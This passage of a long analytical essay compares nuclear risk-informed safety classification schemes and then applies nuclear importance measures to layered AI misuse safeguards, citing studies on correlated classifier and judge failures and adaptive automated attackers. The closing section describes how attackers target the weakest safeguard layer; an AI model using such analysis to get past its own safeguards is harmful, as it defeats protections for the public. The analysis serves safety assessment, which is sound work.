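The approval also covers only older plants, because EPRI derived its list from their designs and operating history. The owner of a newer design, such as Southern Nuclear at Vogtle Units 3 and 4, would have to show that the list suits that design before using the method.

A remaining weakness is that PRAs don't normally model several pipes breaking at once. EPRI had told the NRC that the PRA already accounts for common-cause failure, and the staff corrected that claim. Leaving out simultaneous breaks is sensible for pipes of proven material, but less so if an owner makes the same untried repair in a dozen places.

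### Code Case N-752 and a misunderstanding about quality assurance

Owners can also follow lighter repair rules for pipes without using 10 CFR 50.69. Under ASME's Code Case N-752, they rank Class 2 and Class 3 items by the 2009 method and apply lighter repair and replacement requirements to items ranked low. The advantage is that they can sort single items instead of whole systems. The NRC authorises its use plant by plant. In March 2025 the agency authorised Southern Nuclear to use the code case at Farley, Hatch and Vogtle Units 1 and 2, although the Vogtle units already had permission to use 10 CFR 50.69.

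N-752 does not exempt low-ranked items from 10 CFR 50, Appendix B, the nuclear quality-assurance regulation, though some owners thought it did. In Information Notice 2025-01, issued in February 2025, the NRC (2025) quoted licensees' documents that described these items as "exempt from 10 CFR 50, Appendix B". The NRC authorises N-752 under a provision that allows alternatives to engineering codes, and that provision can't waive Appendix B. An owner who wants to be free of Appendix B has to request an exemption or a licence amendment.

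The mistake is understandable because the NRC lets these owners use lighter quality-assurance procedures for low-ranked items, and may even let them take the items out of the plant's main quality-assurance programme. But Appendix B still applies to these items, and the NRC allows the lighter procedures because it has found that they satisfy it. A footnote in the code case added to the confusion by appearing to exempt the items from a related ASME requirement.

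Two identical pipes with the same ranking can therefore have different legal obligations. 10 CFR 50.69 explicitly exempts a RISC-3 pipe from Appendix B, but the same pipe is still subject to Appendix B under Code Case N-752. The NRC warned that wording that says otherwise could lead to a violation. It reported that new requests to use the code case had improved by September 2025.

### Why software defeats FV

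Two identical valves may fail at different times because they wear differently, but two copies of a program contain the same errors and fail together if the same condition triggers an error in both. Installing a second copy therefore protects against a broken circuit board but not against a mistake in the code. A long run of successful tests also provides little evidence about how the program will behave under conditions the tests never created.

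Nuclear News (2021) described accurate modelling of digital reliability, and of software in particular, as "still quite challenging". Better data may help. A study for the NRC set out to estimate digital reliability from plant experience recorded in an industry reporting system and in the event reports that owners file with the NRC. But owners no longer have to file those reports for RISC-3 equipment, so the NRC's database may miss failures of the digital equipment that plants buy with the least assurance.

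The invented plant shows how a missing probability affects the importance measures. Suppose the same software controls both cooling pumps, and an error in it would stop both. The plant needs the pumps once in 100 years, and its CDF without the software error is 2×10⁻⁵ a year.

| Assumed chance that the software fails when needed | Contribution to CDF per year | FV | RAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.33 | about 330 |
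| 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.048 | about 480 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.005 | about 500 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.0005 | about 500 |

FV ranges from far above its threshold of 0.005 to far below it, so an analyst could get either result by choosing the probability. RAW hardly changes and stays far above the common-cause threshold of 20, so the software ranks high whichever row is right.

### Judging software failure without a number

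An owner who sorts equipment into RISC-3 must still follow § 50.59, the rule on when a plant change needs the NRC's prior approval. The owner must assess, among other things, whether the change makes a malfunction more likely or could cause a new kind of malfunction. Putting identical software into redundant trains might do both.

The NRC (2018) lets engineers answer with a written argument, in a supplement to its Regulatory Issue Summary 2002-22. They have to show that the likelihood of failure is "sufficiently low". This means much lower than that of the single failures in the plant's safety report, and comparable to that of common-cause failures that the report leaves out, such as design flaws and calibration errors. The argument draws on three kinds of evidence:

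- Design features, such as self-testing, separation between trains, or a watchdog timer, which is a circuit that reacts when the software stops responding.
- The quality of the process by which the supplier designed, checked and tested the software.
- Operating experience with similar equipment, running similar software under similar conditions.

Strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. For example, a device simple enough to test very thoroughly may need less operating experience. Engineers must document the argument in enough detail for an outsider to check it. The NRC issued the supplement partly because its inspectors had found inconsistent evaluations under the earlier guidance. The supplement is not meant for replacing the reactor protection system or the system that starts the emergency equipment.

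The standard is hard to apply because it requires comparing two unmeasured likelihoods. Nobody has a figure for the design flaws that safety reports leave out, so two competent engineers could read the same evidence and disagree, with no way to settle it.

The Nuclear Energy Institute's NEI 24-01, issued in June 2024, covers digital equipment in RISC-3. Gasque says it allows plants to buy such equipment without the full set of software quality-assurance documents and without following ISG-06, an NRC guide to licensing digital systems. His employer, the contractor ENERCON, was on the task force that developed the document. The NRC does not appear to have endorsed NEI 24-01. In August 2025 Gasque described the 2018 supplement as the only endorsed guidance for judging the likelihood of software common-cause failure under § 50.59.

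NEI 24-01 reduces the paperwork on how a supplier developed its software, but the 2018 supplement treats the quality of that development as essential to every assessment. When the records are thin, the supplement lets engineers rely more on design features and operating experience. An owner who buys software with fewer documents may therefore save money on the purchase but find it harder to write the argument for the assessment.

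### One utility's radiation monitors

The best public example of digital equipment in RISC-3 is the radiation monitor replacement at Gasque's unnamed utility. The account comes from slides he presented at a conference run by Mirion, which supplied the monitors. His own company did much of the engineering, so neither company is a neutral source.

The utility replaced safety-related monitors in redundant trains. Some monitor the air leaving the containment, and their main safety purpose is to limit off-site doses after a small leak of reactor coolant. Others monitor the air entering the control room, to protect the operators. Gasque describes the monitors as moving from "RISC 1 & 2" to RISC-3, which can't be quite right, because RISC-2 equipment is not safety-related and sorting doesn't change whether equipment is safety-related.

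Like the filter system William Shack asked about in 2001, these monitors barely affect core damage frequency or large early release frequency, so they are likely to rank low whatever their software does. The expert panel is supposed to catch such equipment but seems to do so rarely. Mohammadian quotes the head of Southern Nuclear's programme as saying of radiation monitoring systems (RMS), "I've never met an RMS application that couldn't be recategorized."

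The low ranking removed fewer requirements than it might have. ENERCON had written the purchase specification before NEI 24-01 existed, and the utility's design process still required the safety-related software documents, which Mirion supplied. The utility and ENERCON then did a critical digital review, in which engineers examine a supplier's development process and search the product's history for relevant failures. The new equipment also went through tests at the factory and after installation.

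Because the monitors were in redundant trains, the change needed a full § 50.59 evaluation. ENERCON argued that the likelihood of software common-cause failure was sufficiently low, citing watchdog timers, self-diagnosis, extensive testing, the safety-related development process and operating experience. It also cited the absence of concurrent triggers, meaning that no single condition would set off the same error in both trains at once. That claim needs the most support, because redundant monitors are meant to detect the same radiation at the same time.

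The project shows that a plant can put digital equipment into RISC-3 and keep nearly all of its software assurance. It provides little evidence about how equipment bought with less assurance would perform. A plant that relied on NEI 24-01 would be a better test, but there seems to be no detailed public account of one.

### Assuming the failure

When analysts lack a failure probability they trust, they can assume the component fails and examine what protection would remain. The 2009 pipe method does this explicitly. EPRI's limit on conditional core damage probability (CCDP) does it too, because it amounts to requiring about one surviving train. The monitors' low rank also didn't depend on an estimate of how often their software fails.

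The § 50.59 argument about software takes the opposite order. Engineers judge the likelihood of failure first, and if they find it sufficiently low, they don't have to consider the effects. This looks backwards for software, because nobody can measure the likelihood. The practice is easier to defend for RISC-3 equipment, because engineers have already considered what the plant would lose when sorting it. The 2018 supplement excludes the reactor protection system from this practice.

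An analyst who assumes that a component fails must still know what else the failure would disable. EPRI's first version missed this for pipes, since some breaks looked harmless until the NRC staff considered where the water would go. A software error can affect every place that runs the same code. If a plant installed one digital platform in its radiation monitors, chillers and ventilation, each system could rank low on the assumption that the others still worked. The industry guideline neglects failures shared between systems because their designs differ, but that reason doesn't hold when they run the same software. The 2018 supplement tells engineers to look for common software across interconnected systems, but systems can share an error without being connected. To catch such errors, an owner would need a record of where each platform is installed, and would have to assume that all the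 copies fail together.

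## Finland's safety classes and the proposed US Appendix T

A badly wrong failure estimate does the most harm when an owner uses it to drop requirements, as 10 CFR 50.69 allows. Finnish owners use the same kind of risk model mainly to find components whose safety class is too low. Appendix T, proposed in the US in July 2026, would let builders grade quality assurance by safety and risk, but only at plants that repeat an earlier one.

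### Fixed rules first

Finnish owners, like US owners, start with fixed rules, but the Finnish rules have five classes instead of two. Helander (2024) describes them in *Comparison and Examples of Risk-informed Safety Classification in Different Countries*, using the 2019 guides of the Finnish regulator, STUK.

| Class | Main contents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nuclear fuel, the reactor vessel, and parts of the cooling circuit whose failure would cause a leak too large for normal systems to make up |
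| 2 | Systems that bring the reactor under control in a postulated accident and keep it there; parts whose failure would cause a smaller leak |
| 3 | Systems for ordinary disturbances, for severe accidents and for reaching a long-term safe state; diverse backups; fuel handling; fixed radiation monitors |
| EYT/STUK | Fire protection, equipment for some accidents beyond the original design, and other supporting safety functions |
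| EYT | Everything else |

A higher class means stricter quality requirements at every stage from design to operation.

The owner then calculates each item's importance with a PRA and compares it with the item's class. The US minimum is a PRA of internal events at full power, but the Finnish PRA must also cover fires, floods, earthquakes, shutdown, large releases and the spent fuel stored at the plant. It may leave out only malevolent acts. The owner submits the comparison to STUK when applying for a construction licence, updates it for the operating licence, and revises it when later design changes require it. STUK prescribes no method or cut-offs, so each owner proposes its own.

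If an item has a low class but ranks high in the PRA, the owner may have to raise its class. Helander reports that owners generally don't lower the class of a high-class item that ranks low. One STUK guide requires each item's class to correspond to its safety significance, which on its own could justify lowering a class. But another guide gives priority to the fixed rules, and an owner has to justify any departure from them carefully.

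### Nineteen mismatched systems

Helander gives the results for a Finnish pressurised-water reactor at the construction-licence stage. The analysts ranked whole systems as high, medium or low by plotting pairs of measures against each other. One plot compared RAW, which Finnish analysts call the risk increase factor, with the system's share of total risk. Another compared that share with a conditional probability of core damage or large release, the kind of measure US owners use for pipes.

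| Measure | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| RAW | 2 | 10 |
| Share of total risk | 0.005 | none |
| Conditional probability of core damage | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Conditional probability of a large release | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ |

The US guideline also uses 2 and 0.005 for single components, and the upper limits on the conditional probabilities match those in the 2009 US pipe method.

Rankings by RAW and share of risk agreed fairly well with the fixed rules. Rankings by the conditional probabilities agreed less well and rated some systems in the lowest class as medium or high importance. Helander lists 19 systems with major mismatches.

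| Systems | Class from the rules | Importance in the PRA |
|---|---|---|
| Three systems that remove heat from the reactor, two station blackout generators, two control-building ventilation systems, and two power supplies for accidents beyond the original design | 3 | High |
| Four trains that supply coolant to the ventilation | EYT/STUK | High |
| Medium-voltage power for normal operation | EYT | High |
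| Feedwater piping | EYT/STUK | Medium |
| Turbine bypass, two turbine cylinders and turbine bearings | EYT | Medium |

The blackout generators resemble the cases that showed the limits of the US safety-related label, because they matter in an accident that the fixed rules treat as secondary. The ventilation coolers show how much a component's importance depends on the plant. Southern Nuclear could buy a commercial chilled-water pump at Vogtle, but all four cooling trains ranked high at the Finnish plant.

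The case for putting the turbine bearings in a higher class is weaker. They probably rank medium because a turbine failure can shut the reactor down, and any unplanned shutdown carries a small chance of core damage. The lower limit of 10⁻⁶ is easy to reach. If the invented plant had one such shutdown a year, and shutdowns caused a twentieth of its CDF of 2×10⁻⁵, each would carry a core-damage probability of 10⁻⁶. Buying bearings to a nuclear standard might do little to reduce that probability.

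A system can also rank high because of a few of its parts. The owner still has to repeat the comparison for individual components, the level at which a higher class would change the quality requirements.

In all 19 cases, the system was more important in the PRA than its class implied. Helander also found that class 2 systems generally had low conditional probabilities, which suggests that some may be less important than their class implies. The list includes no mismatches of this kind, presumably because owners would seldom act on them.

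### What upward movement gains and loses

Helander's figures for three systems at a US boiling-water plant give an idea of what Finnish owners forgo.

| System | Safety-related items sorted | Of these, ranked low | Other items sorted | Of these, ranked high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual heat removal | 3,082 | 1,405 (46%) | 1,377 | 27 (2%) |
| Main steam | 1,763 | 948 (54%) | 3,088 | 294 (10%) |
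| Ventilation | 1,404 | 1,398 (99.6%) | 2,585 | 1 (0.04%) |

The US owner could relax requirements on 3,751 items and had to give more attention to 322. Another 3,251, about a fifth of the total, had no class because they also belonged to systems that nobody had sorted yet. Under Finnish practice, the owner would have considered raising the safety class of the 322 and left the 3,751 as they were.

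That comparison somewhat overstates the loss, because Finland's five classes already grade components by safety importance to some extent. The Finnish rules can put a reactor vessel and a minor isolation valve in different classes before anyone consults a PRA, whereas US rules label both safety-related.

The advantage is that an error in the PRA can't reduce assurance. If the PRA leaves out a type of grease that hardens under accident conditions, the valve still gets the treatment its class requires. The paired valves from the whole-class test would not be a problem either, and the owner would not have to justify a factor of 3 or 5.

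The drawback is that assurance work can only grow. Owners keep paying and waiting for nuclear-grade parts that hardly affect risk. They also have less reason than US owners to improve their risk models, because doing so would mostly reveal more items to upgrade. STUK avoids part of this problem by requiring a full PRA from the start. But owners also propose their own criteria, and strict ones can only cost them money, so the approach depends heavily on how closely STUK reviews them.

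Helander's list of good practices combines a full PRA, as in Finland, with a standard method for the whole industry, as in the United States. It also supports lower quality requirements for components of low importance, not only moving components to a higher class.

### Appendix T

NRC (2026) announced the package containing Appendix T on 1 July. The appendix would be a voluntary alternative to Appendix B, the 1970 nuclear quality-assurance regulation. According to the NRC's explanation of the proposal, critics had called Appendix B inflexible, out of date on software and unfamiliar to many suppliers. Appendix T draws on ISO 19443, an international standard for nuclear suppliers. It has requirements for software and 11 general criteria, compared with 18 in Appendix B.

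An applicant would write a quality management system, including a method for grading the requirements by safety and risk, and the NRC would have to approve it. The explanation gives no cut-offs comparable to those for FV and RAW. To use the appendix, an applicant would have to meet three conditions:

1. The plant repeats an earlier design, and the application identifies the first plant as its reference.
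2. Any departures from the first plant leave its safety equipment unchanged in classification, design, manufacture, construction and operation.
3. The application includes procedures and work processes for using the appendix.

The NRC's reason for the first two conditions is that a first plant's detailed design and quality procedures are often unfinished when the agency reviews its licence application. The NRC therefore inspects suppliers during construction. The builder of a repeat plant can show a finished design and manufacturing methods that the NRC has already checked, so further supplier inspections may be unnecessary. In NRC's *737th Meeting Advisory Committee On Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)* (2026), the transcript of a meeting on 8 July, Deanna Zhang of the NRC explained that an earlier version would have removed these inspections outright. Staff had since softened this part, so the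 agency could still inspect a supplier after a defect report or an allegation.

### The advisory committee's letter

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), sent on 24 July, concludes that Appendix T is an adequate substitute for Appendix B at repeat plants. It also suggests using the public comments to reconsider limiting Appendix T to such plants. Under that limit, a supplier that sells to both a first plant and its successors might have to run two quality programmes.

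One member, Walter Kirchner, had argued the other way at the July meeting. He thought Appendix B sets a standard for the safety of the product, while Appendix T sets one for managing the process, so extending Appendix T to first plants would "dilute the quality standards". He thought the proposal's real purpose was to widen the supply chain, and that it was about right for repeat plants.

The disagreement depends on whether Appendix T provides as much assurance as Appendix B. The staff told the committee that Appendix T fully supports every attribute of quality in Appendix B. If so, the NRC has little reason to deny it to first plants. If Kirchner is right, experience gained at the first plant has to supply the assurance that Appendix T lacks. The NRC could open the appendix to first plants while continuing to inspect their suppliers.

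The committee also found that the draft inconsistently treated equipment that is safety-significant but not safety-related, the counterpart of RISC-2. The draft did not always make clear whether Appendix T covered such equipment when applicants had selected it under other NRC guidance that uses different names. The software requirement for digital controls covered only design-basis conditions, although this equipment often matters because of accidents beyond those conditions. Zhang had told the committee that staff had broadened the software section. Either the letter refers to an earlier draft or the change didn't go far enough.

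Another NRC official, Mike Franovich, told the same meeting that the agency was working to finalise the package later in 2026. As of early December, Appendix T still appears to be a proposal. The February 2027 date in the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's timeline now looks more realistic.

### New designs under Part 53

A new design has no earlier plant to copy and no failure record. Its developer can choose to license it under Part 53, which took effect on 29 April 2026, according to American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* (2026). eCFR's *§ 53.460 Safety categorization and special treatments* lists three classes of equipment: safety-related, non-safety-related but safety-significant, and non-safety-significant. Equipment is safety-related if the applicant relies on it to meet the safety criteria for design-basis accidents. Other equipment is safety-significant if the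 applicant relies on it for defense in depth or for a function that matters to risk. The applicant makes these judgments by analysing possible accidents and assuming how reliable the equipment will be. Special treatment must ensure that the equipment achieves that reliability, under the definitions in eCFR's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026). The definition of defense in depth calls for at least two independent layers, to allow for what the analysis may have missed.

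### Starting points, directions and experience

| Scheme | Starting class | How risk results may move it | Experience needed before assurance falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 CFR 50.69 | Safety-related or not, by fixed rules | Treatment can rise or fall; the old label stays | Failure data for the PRA, but none from lighter treatment |
| Finland | One of five, by fixed rules | Up; down only with careful justification | No set amount, because owners rarely reduce assurance |
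| Appendix T | The first plant's classification | Class stays fixed; quality requirements vary with safety and risk | A completed first plant |
| Part 53 | None; analysis sets the first class | Risk analysis helps set the class | None from the same design |

The US starting class may also come to depend on risk estimates. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, draft guidance in the July package would count an initiating event as design-basis if it is expected at least once in 10,000 years. The first valve in the invented plant matters only in an accident expected once in 100,000 years. Unless the upper estimate of that accident's frequency reached once in 10,000 years, it would fall below the threshold, and the valve could lose its safety-related label.

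Appendix T could discourage improvements because it restricts changes for the better as well as for the worse. At the July meeting, committee member Craig Harrington asked whether a builder that found a better way to manufacture a component would have to return to Appendix B. The second condition, read literally, raises the same problem for classification. If a newer PRA showed that a component belonged in a higher class, raising it would be a change from the first plant.

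Appendix T is the only one of these schemes that requires experience with an earlier plant before allowing lighter assurance, but it is vague about how much experience is needed. The NRC's explanation defines a repeat plant as one that follows a first plant already "designed, constructed, and operated", and sets no minimum period of operation. Zhang said staff had changed an "and" in the definition to "or". If she meant this phrase, the first plant might not need to have operated.

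Even two years of operation would provide little evidence about reliability. Testing four valves every three months would produce 32 results in that time. If none failed, the true failure probability could still be as high as 9 percent, at 95 percent confidence. By comparison, the low-ranked valves in the whole-class test failed 0.2 percent of the time.

The first plant would also have bought its equipment under Appendix B, from suppliers open to routine NRC inspection. Its record would show whether the design works, but would provide much less evidence about the same part from a new supplier working under Appendix T, and attracting new suppliers is one of the proposal's aims. Owners using 10 CFR 50.69 have the same gap in their evidence. Neither scheme requires owners to try lighter assurance on some components and compare their failures with those of the rest before extending it.

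## A layered AI misuse safeguard sorted by the nuclear thresholds

An AI developer sorting its safeguards by importance would have even less failure data than a nuclear plant owner, but it could build the same kind of model. No published work appears to have applied the FV and RAW thresholds to AI safeguards. The calculation below is original and uses invented failure probabilities.

### The layers

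Developers' documents from 2025 and 2026 describe much the same safeguards against people who want an AI model's help in causing serious harm:

- Refusal training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests.
- Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check each request and each answer and block the harmful ones.
- Account monitoring looks for patterns of misuse, often after the event, and can lead to a ban.
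- Weight security protects the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, from theft.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the first three for one of the company's most capable models. The company says that each is imperfect alone but that together they make the model very difficult to misuse. It sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that when a biology classifier fires, the request goes to a model with less biological capability.

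The fourth layer appears in Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* (May 2025), which pairs limits on misuse with controls against theft of the model weights. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 2025) also lists model training, detection, monitoring and enforcement, and security controls. The list had changed little by September 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI cited better refusal training for GPT-6 Astra, further protections against misuse, and monitoring that can stop activity in progress.

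Weight security differs from the other layers because a thief can run a stolen copy of the model on other computers, where the developer's classifiers and monitoring don't operate.

### Sorting the layers

A misuse campaign here means one person's or group's sustained attempt to get harmful help. In the invented example, refusal training fails in 20 percent of campaigns and account monitoring in 50 percent. The input and output classifiers each fail separately in 5 percent, and a shared cause makes both fail in 1 percent. Weight security fails in one campaign in 1,000, which lets thieves get the weights. Harm follows if weight security fails, or if refusal training, account monitoring and both classifiers all fail.

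The model has three minimal cut sets:

1. Refusal training and monitoring fail, and so does each classifier separately: 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00025.
2. Refusal training and monitoring fail, and the classifiers fail together: 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.001.
3. Weight security fails: 0.001.

The total is 0.00225, so about one campaign in 444 succeeds. If refusal training never worked, the first two cut sets would grow fivefold, from 0.00125 to 0.00625, and the total would rise to 0.00725. That is 3.2 times as high, so refusal training has a RAW of 3.2.

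| Failure | Probability per campaign | FV | RAW | RAW threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 0.2 | 0.56 | 3.2 | 2 |
| Account monitoring | 0.5 | 0.56 | 1.6 | 2 |
| One classifier, by itself | 0.05 | 0.11 | 3.1 | 2 |
| Both classifiers, shared cause | 0.01 | 0.44 | 45 | 20 |
| Weight security | 0.001 | 0.44 | 445 | 2 |

Every safeguard ranks high. Monitoring is below its RAW threshold, but a component ranks high if it exceeds any one threshold, and the lowest FV in the table is 22 times the FV threshold of 0.005.

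The industry guideline requires adding up the FV from a component's separate and shared failures. This gives each classifier an FV of 0.56 (0.11 + 0.44, added before rounding), exactly the same as refusal training and monitoring. The values match because a campaign that uses the developer's own service has to get past all four layers, so all four appear in every cut set of that kind. FV can't rank layers arranged this way, however much they differ in reliability.

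### Why no low tier appears

If every cut set in a model contains at least one failure, the FVs of all the failures add up to at least 1, because each cut set counts once for every failure in it. The average FV among n failures is therefore at least 1/n. The FVs of the six failures in the example (counting each classifier once) add up to 2.2, an average of 0.37. An average as low as 0.005 requires at least 200 failures. The South Texas PRA ranked about 2,400 items, so the average could be as low as about 0.0004, and a threshold of 0.005 picked out items with unusually high FVs.

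Adding the safeguards the example omits would not change the result much. In a May 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic says it lets some manually vetted users work without the classifiers' restrictions. Suppose one campaign in 1,000 came from a user who had wrongly passed the vetting. Only refusal training and monitoring would stand in the way, so such campaigns would add 0.001 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.0001 to the total. The vetting would have an FV of 0.04 and a RAW of about 44, so it would rank high too.

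Some safeguards would fall into the low tier if another layer were weak enough. If thieves got the weights in one campaign in four, the total would be about 0.25, and the other safeguards would each have an FV just under 0.005. Their RAWs would also be below the thresholds, and the highest would be 1.4, for the shared classifier failure. A developer could therefore qualify its refusal training, classifiers and monitoring for less testing by protecting its weights badly.

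### The ceiling on RAW

The RAW thresholds cause a different problem, because an unreliable safeguard may be unable to reach them. An item that fails with probability p cannot have a RAW above 1/p, as the identity from the first section shows when FV is at its maximum of 1:

RAW = 1 + FV(1 − p)/p ≤ 1 + (1 − p)/p = 1/p

A layer that fails half the time already lets through half of what would get through without it, so removing it can at most double the total risk. Rearranging the identity gives the share of risk an item needs to reach a threshold t, which is FV = (t − 1)p/(1 − p).

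| Failure probability | Highest possible RAW | FV needed for a RAW of 2 | FV needed for a RAW of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | Impossible |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.25 | Impossible |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.053 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.010 | 0.19 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.019 |

A valve that fails once in 1,000 demands reaches a RAW of 2 when it accounts for a thousandth of the plant's risk. Account monitoring has a failure probability of 0.5, so its RAW could not exceed 2 even if every harmful campaign had to get past it. In the example, monitoring is still classed as high because of its FV, but a scheme that raised the FV threshold to create a low tier would lose this protection against classing monitoring too low.

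The same ceiling applies to common-cause failures. A shared failure with a probability above 0.05 cannot reach the threshold of 20. This would matter little if such failures were rare among AI safeguards.

### Whether AI safeguards fail together

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured shared failures among five safeguards that check an AI agent's proposed actions before they run. The test used 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which needed blocking. One safeguard was a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in an action's text, and the other four were language models acting as judges.

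Two of the judges each missed 10.5 percent of the actions that needed blocking. If their errors were independent, 1.1 percent of those actions would have gotten past both judges, but 5.2 percent did, or 29 actions. The rules alone missed 13.4 percent. Only 1.3 percent got past both the rules and one of these judges, close to the 1.4 percent expected if their errors were independent.

So when one of the two judges missed an action, the other missed it about half the time. Doug True put the usual figure at 1 to 10 percent for similar nuclear components in one system. If an analyst treated the judges' joint misses as one shared failure with a probability of 0.052, that failure's RAW could not exceed 19, so the pair would fall below the nuclear threshold for common-cause failures no matter what depended on it.

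This overlap has a large effect on the invented example. Each classifier fails in about 6 percent of campaigns, counting both its own failures and the shared ones. The table keeps that rate fixed and changes only how often the other classifier fails at the same time.

| When one classifier fails, the other also fails | Chance that both fail | Total risk per campaign | RAW of the shared failure |
|---|---|---|---|
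| 6% of the time (independent) | 0.0036 | 0.0014 | No shared failure |
| About 21% (the example) | 0.0125 | 0.00225 | 45 |
| 50% (as for the two judges) | 0.03 | 0.004 | 25 |

Total risk nearly triples from the first row to the last. But between the second and third rows, the RAW of the shared failure falls from 45 to 25, because the failure has become more likely, which lowers its maximum possible RAW. An analyst who looked only at RAW would think the shared failure had become less important.

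Adding more classifiers of the same kind would help little. *SAGE* (2026), a proposed framework for layered guardrails, proves that extra layers cannot reduce the chance that all layers miss below the probability of a common cause. In the example, adding an unlimited number of classifiers with the same weakness would cut the total only from 0.00225 to 0.002. *SAGE* recommends layers that differ in vendor, training data and type of input.

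Changing the vendor may not be enough. Yang found no advantage in pairing judges from different vendors after excluding a judge whose model version nobody had recorded. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports a similar problem in software. In a study by Nogueira and colleagues, programs written by twelve AI models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as expected for independent programs.

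Yang's fixed rules seem to complement a judge better, but the evidence is limited. The joint misses were too few to establish independence, and the rules missed 53 percent of a set of cloud and infrastructure actions that they did not target. Yang's added rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's own misses by a fifth but stopped nothing that any group of three judges had let through. A good score for one safeguard alone is therefore weak evidence of how much it adds, which is a reason to prefer measures such as FV and RAW that account for the other layers.

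These actions did not come from an adversary who adapted to the safeguards. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) used automated attackers that did adapt. Their experiment placed seven safeguards around two open-weight language models from 2023, both much weaker than current ones, and tested 100 kinds of harmful request.

Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the same kinds of request can get past two safeguards when the attacker adapts to each separately. The second is whether both safeguards fail on the same prompt, which is what a joint failure in a cut set means. The third is how much gets through the whole stack. A developer most needs to know the third, and the answers to the first two don't determine it.

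On the first question, no pair of safeguards had a correlation distinguishable from the baseline of 0.62, which was the correlation between two runs of the same attack on an unprotected model. Much of the overlap arose because some requests were easier to get answered than others. On the last question, estimates built up from single safeguards were too optimistic in every comparison with enough data to tell. The estimated refusal rate for harmless requests was also too low, at 60 percent, when the whole stack refused 83 percent.

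The most effective safeguard let through 3 percent of one automated attack and 19 percent of another. Attackers look for the weakest layer, so a safeguard's failure probability can change as soon as they find a better approach, whereas a pump's failure rate does not rise because somebody has studied the plant's weak points. If the probability of one of the invented classifiers failing by itself rose from 0.05 to 0.3, total risk would rise to 0.0035, and the classifier's RAW would drop from 3.1 to 2.0, exactly on the threshold.

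### Different thresholds or finer components

In its 2000 letter on importance measures, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards cited another set of cut-offs then in use. An item ranked high if its FV was above 0.1, if its RAW was above 100, or if its FV was above 0.005 and its RAW was above 2. Every invented safeguard still ranks high under these cut-offs.

A much higher FV threshold would not help either. The four layers on the developer's service share an FV of 0.56, so a threshold of 0.6 would remove them all from the high class. With a RAW threshold of 100, only weight security would stay in that class. If the developer then relaxed its assurance of the four layers and they failed three times as often (monitoring's failure rate can only double), total risk would rise to 0.0325, about 14 times its present level. The thresholds alone would not rule out that increase, but the whole-class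 test would.

RAW at least ranks the layers in a usable order: weight security, the pair of classifiers, refusal training, then monitoring. The ranking reflects how much harm could result if a layer were completely neglected, so it is a reasonable guide to where assurance should go. A developer with so few safeguards hardly needs a threshold to use the ranking.

Splitting the safeguards into smaller parts would bring their number closer to the number of components in a plant. Suppose weight security depends on 100 controls, and theft succeeds if any one fails. Each fails in one campaign in 100,000, so the overall probability is still 0.001. Each control has an FV of 0.0044, just under the threshold, but a RAW of 445. Now suppose instead that a thief has to pass three barriers, each of which fails one time in ten. Each barrier has a RAW of only 5, but an FV of 0.44. Every part still ranks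 high in both arrangements.

A finer model produces a low tier only if some of the parts it separates out matter little. An example might be the classifier coverage for a product feature that one campaign in 1,000 uses. If that coverage fails one time in 100, its FV is 0.0004 and its RAW is 1.04. But if the developer stopped maintaining it and attackers noticed, every campaign could move to that feature, and total risk would rise to about 45 times its present level. The low ranking holds only while attackers ignore the part. This condition does not apply to a plant, because the accidents in its PRA do not target the least tested valve.

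Splitting also has a practical limit. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that engineers can't easily break a modern neural network into smaller mechanical parts with their own failure rates, as they do with a power grid. A developer could split the access controls around the weights this way, but not the refusal training inside the model.

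### Absolute limits and the numbers they need

FV and RAW do not depend on the number of campaigns, because it cancels out of both ratios. But in the example, one campaign a year would lead to one success in 444 years, while 1,000 campaigns a year would lead to more than two successes a year. An absolute limit accounts for this difference, as the limits on CDF do for a plant.

Suppose the developer will accept at most one extra successful campaign per century, or 0.01 a year, from the complete loss of a low-ranked safeguard.

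| Safeguard lost | Extra successes per year, 1 campaign a year | Extra successes per year, 10 campaigns a year |
|---|---|---|
| Account monitoring | 0.00125 | 0.0125 |
| Refusal training | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Both classifiers | 0.099 | 0.99 |
| Weight security | 1.0 | 10 |

With one campaign a year, monitoring and refusal training fall into a low class. They also pass the whole-class test at a factor of 3, which adds 0.00625 a year, but not at a factor of 5, which adds 0.01125. With ten campaigns a year, there is no low class. The limit gives a more sensible result than the ratios, but applying it requires knowing the number of campaigns and how much harm a success would do.

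Researchers have begun to estimate such numbers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites the aviation rule that failures which would prevent a safe landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. The paper's method, developed at the research organisation SaferAI, multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. Analysts first estimate the risk without AI, then ask experts how each factor would change if an AI system could complete particular benchmark tasks.

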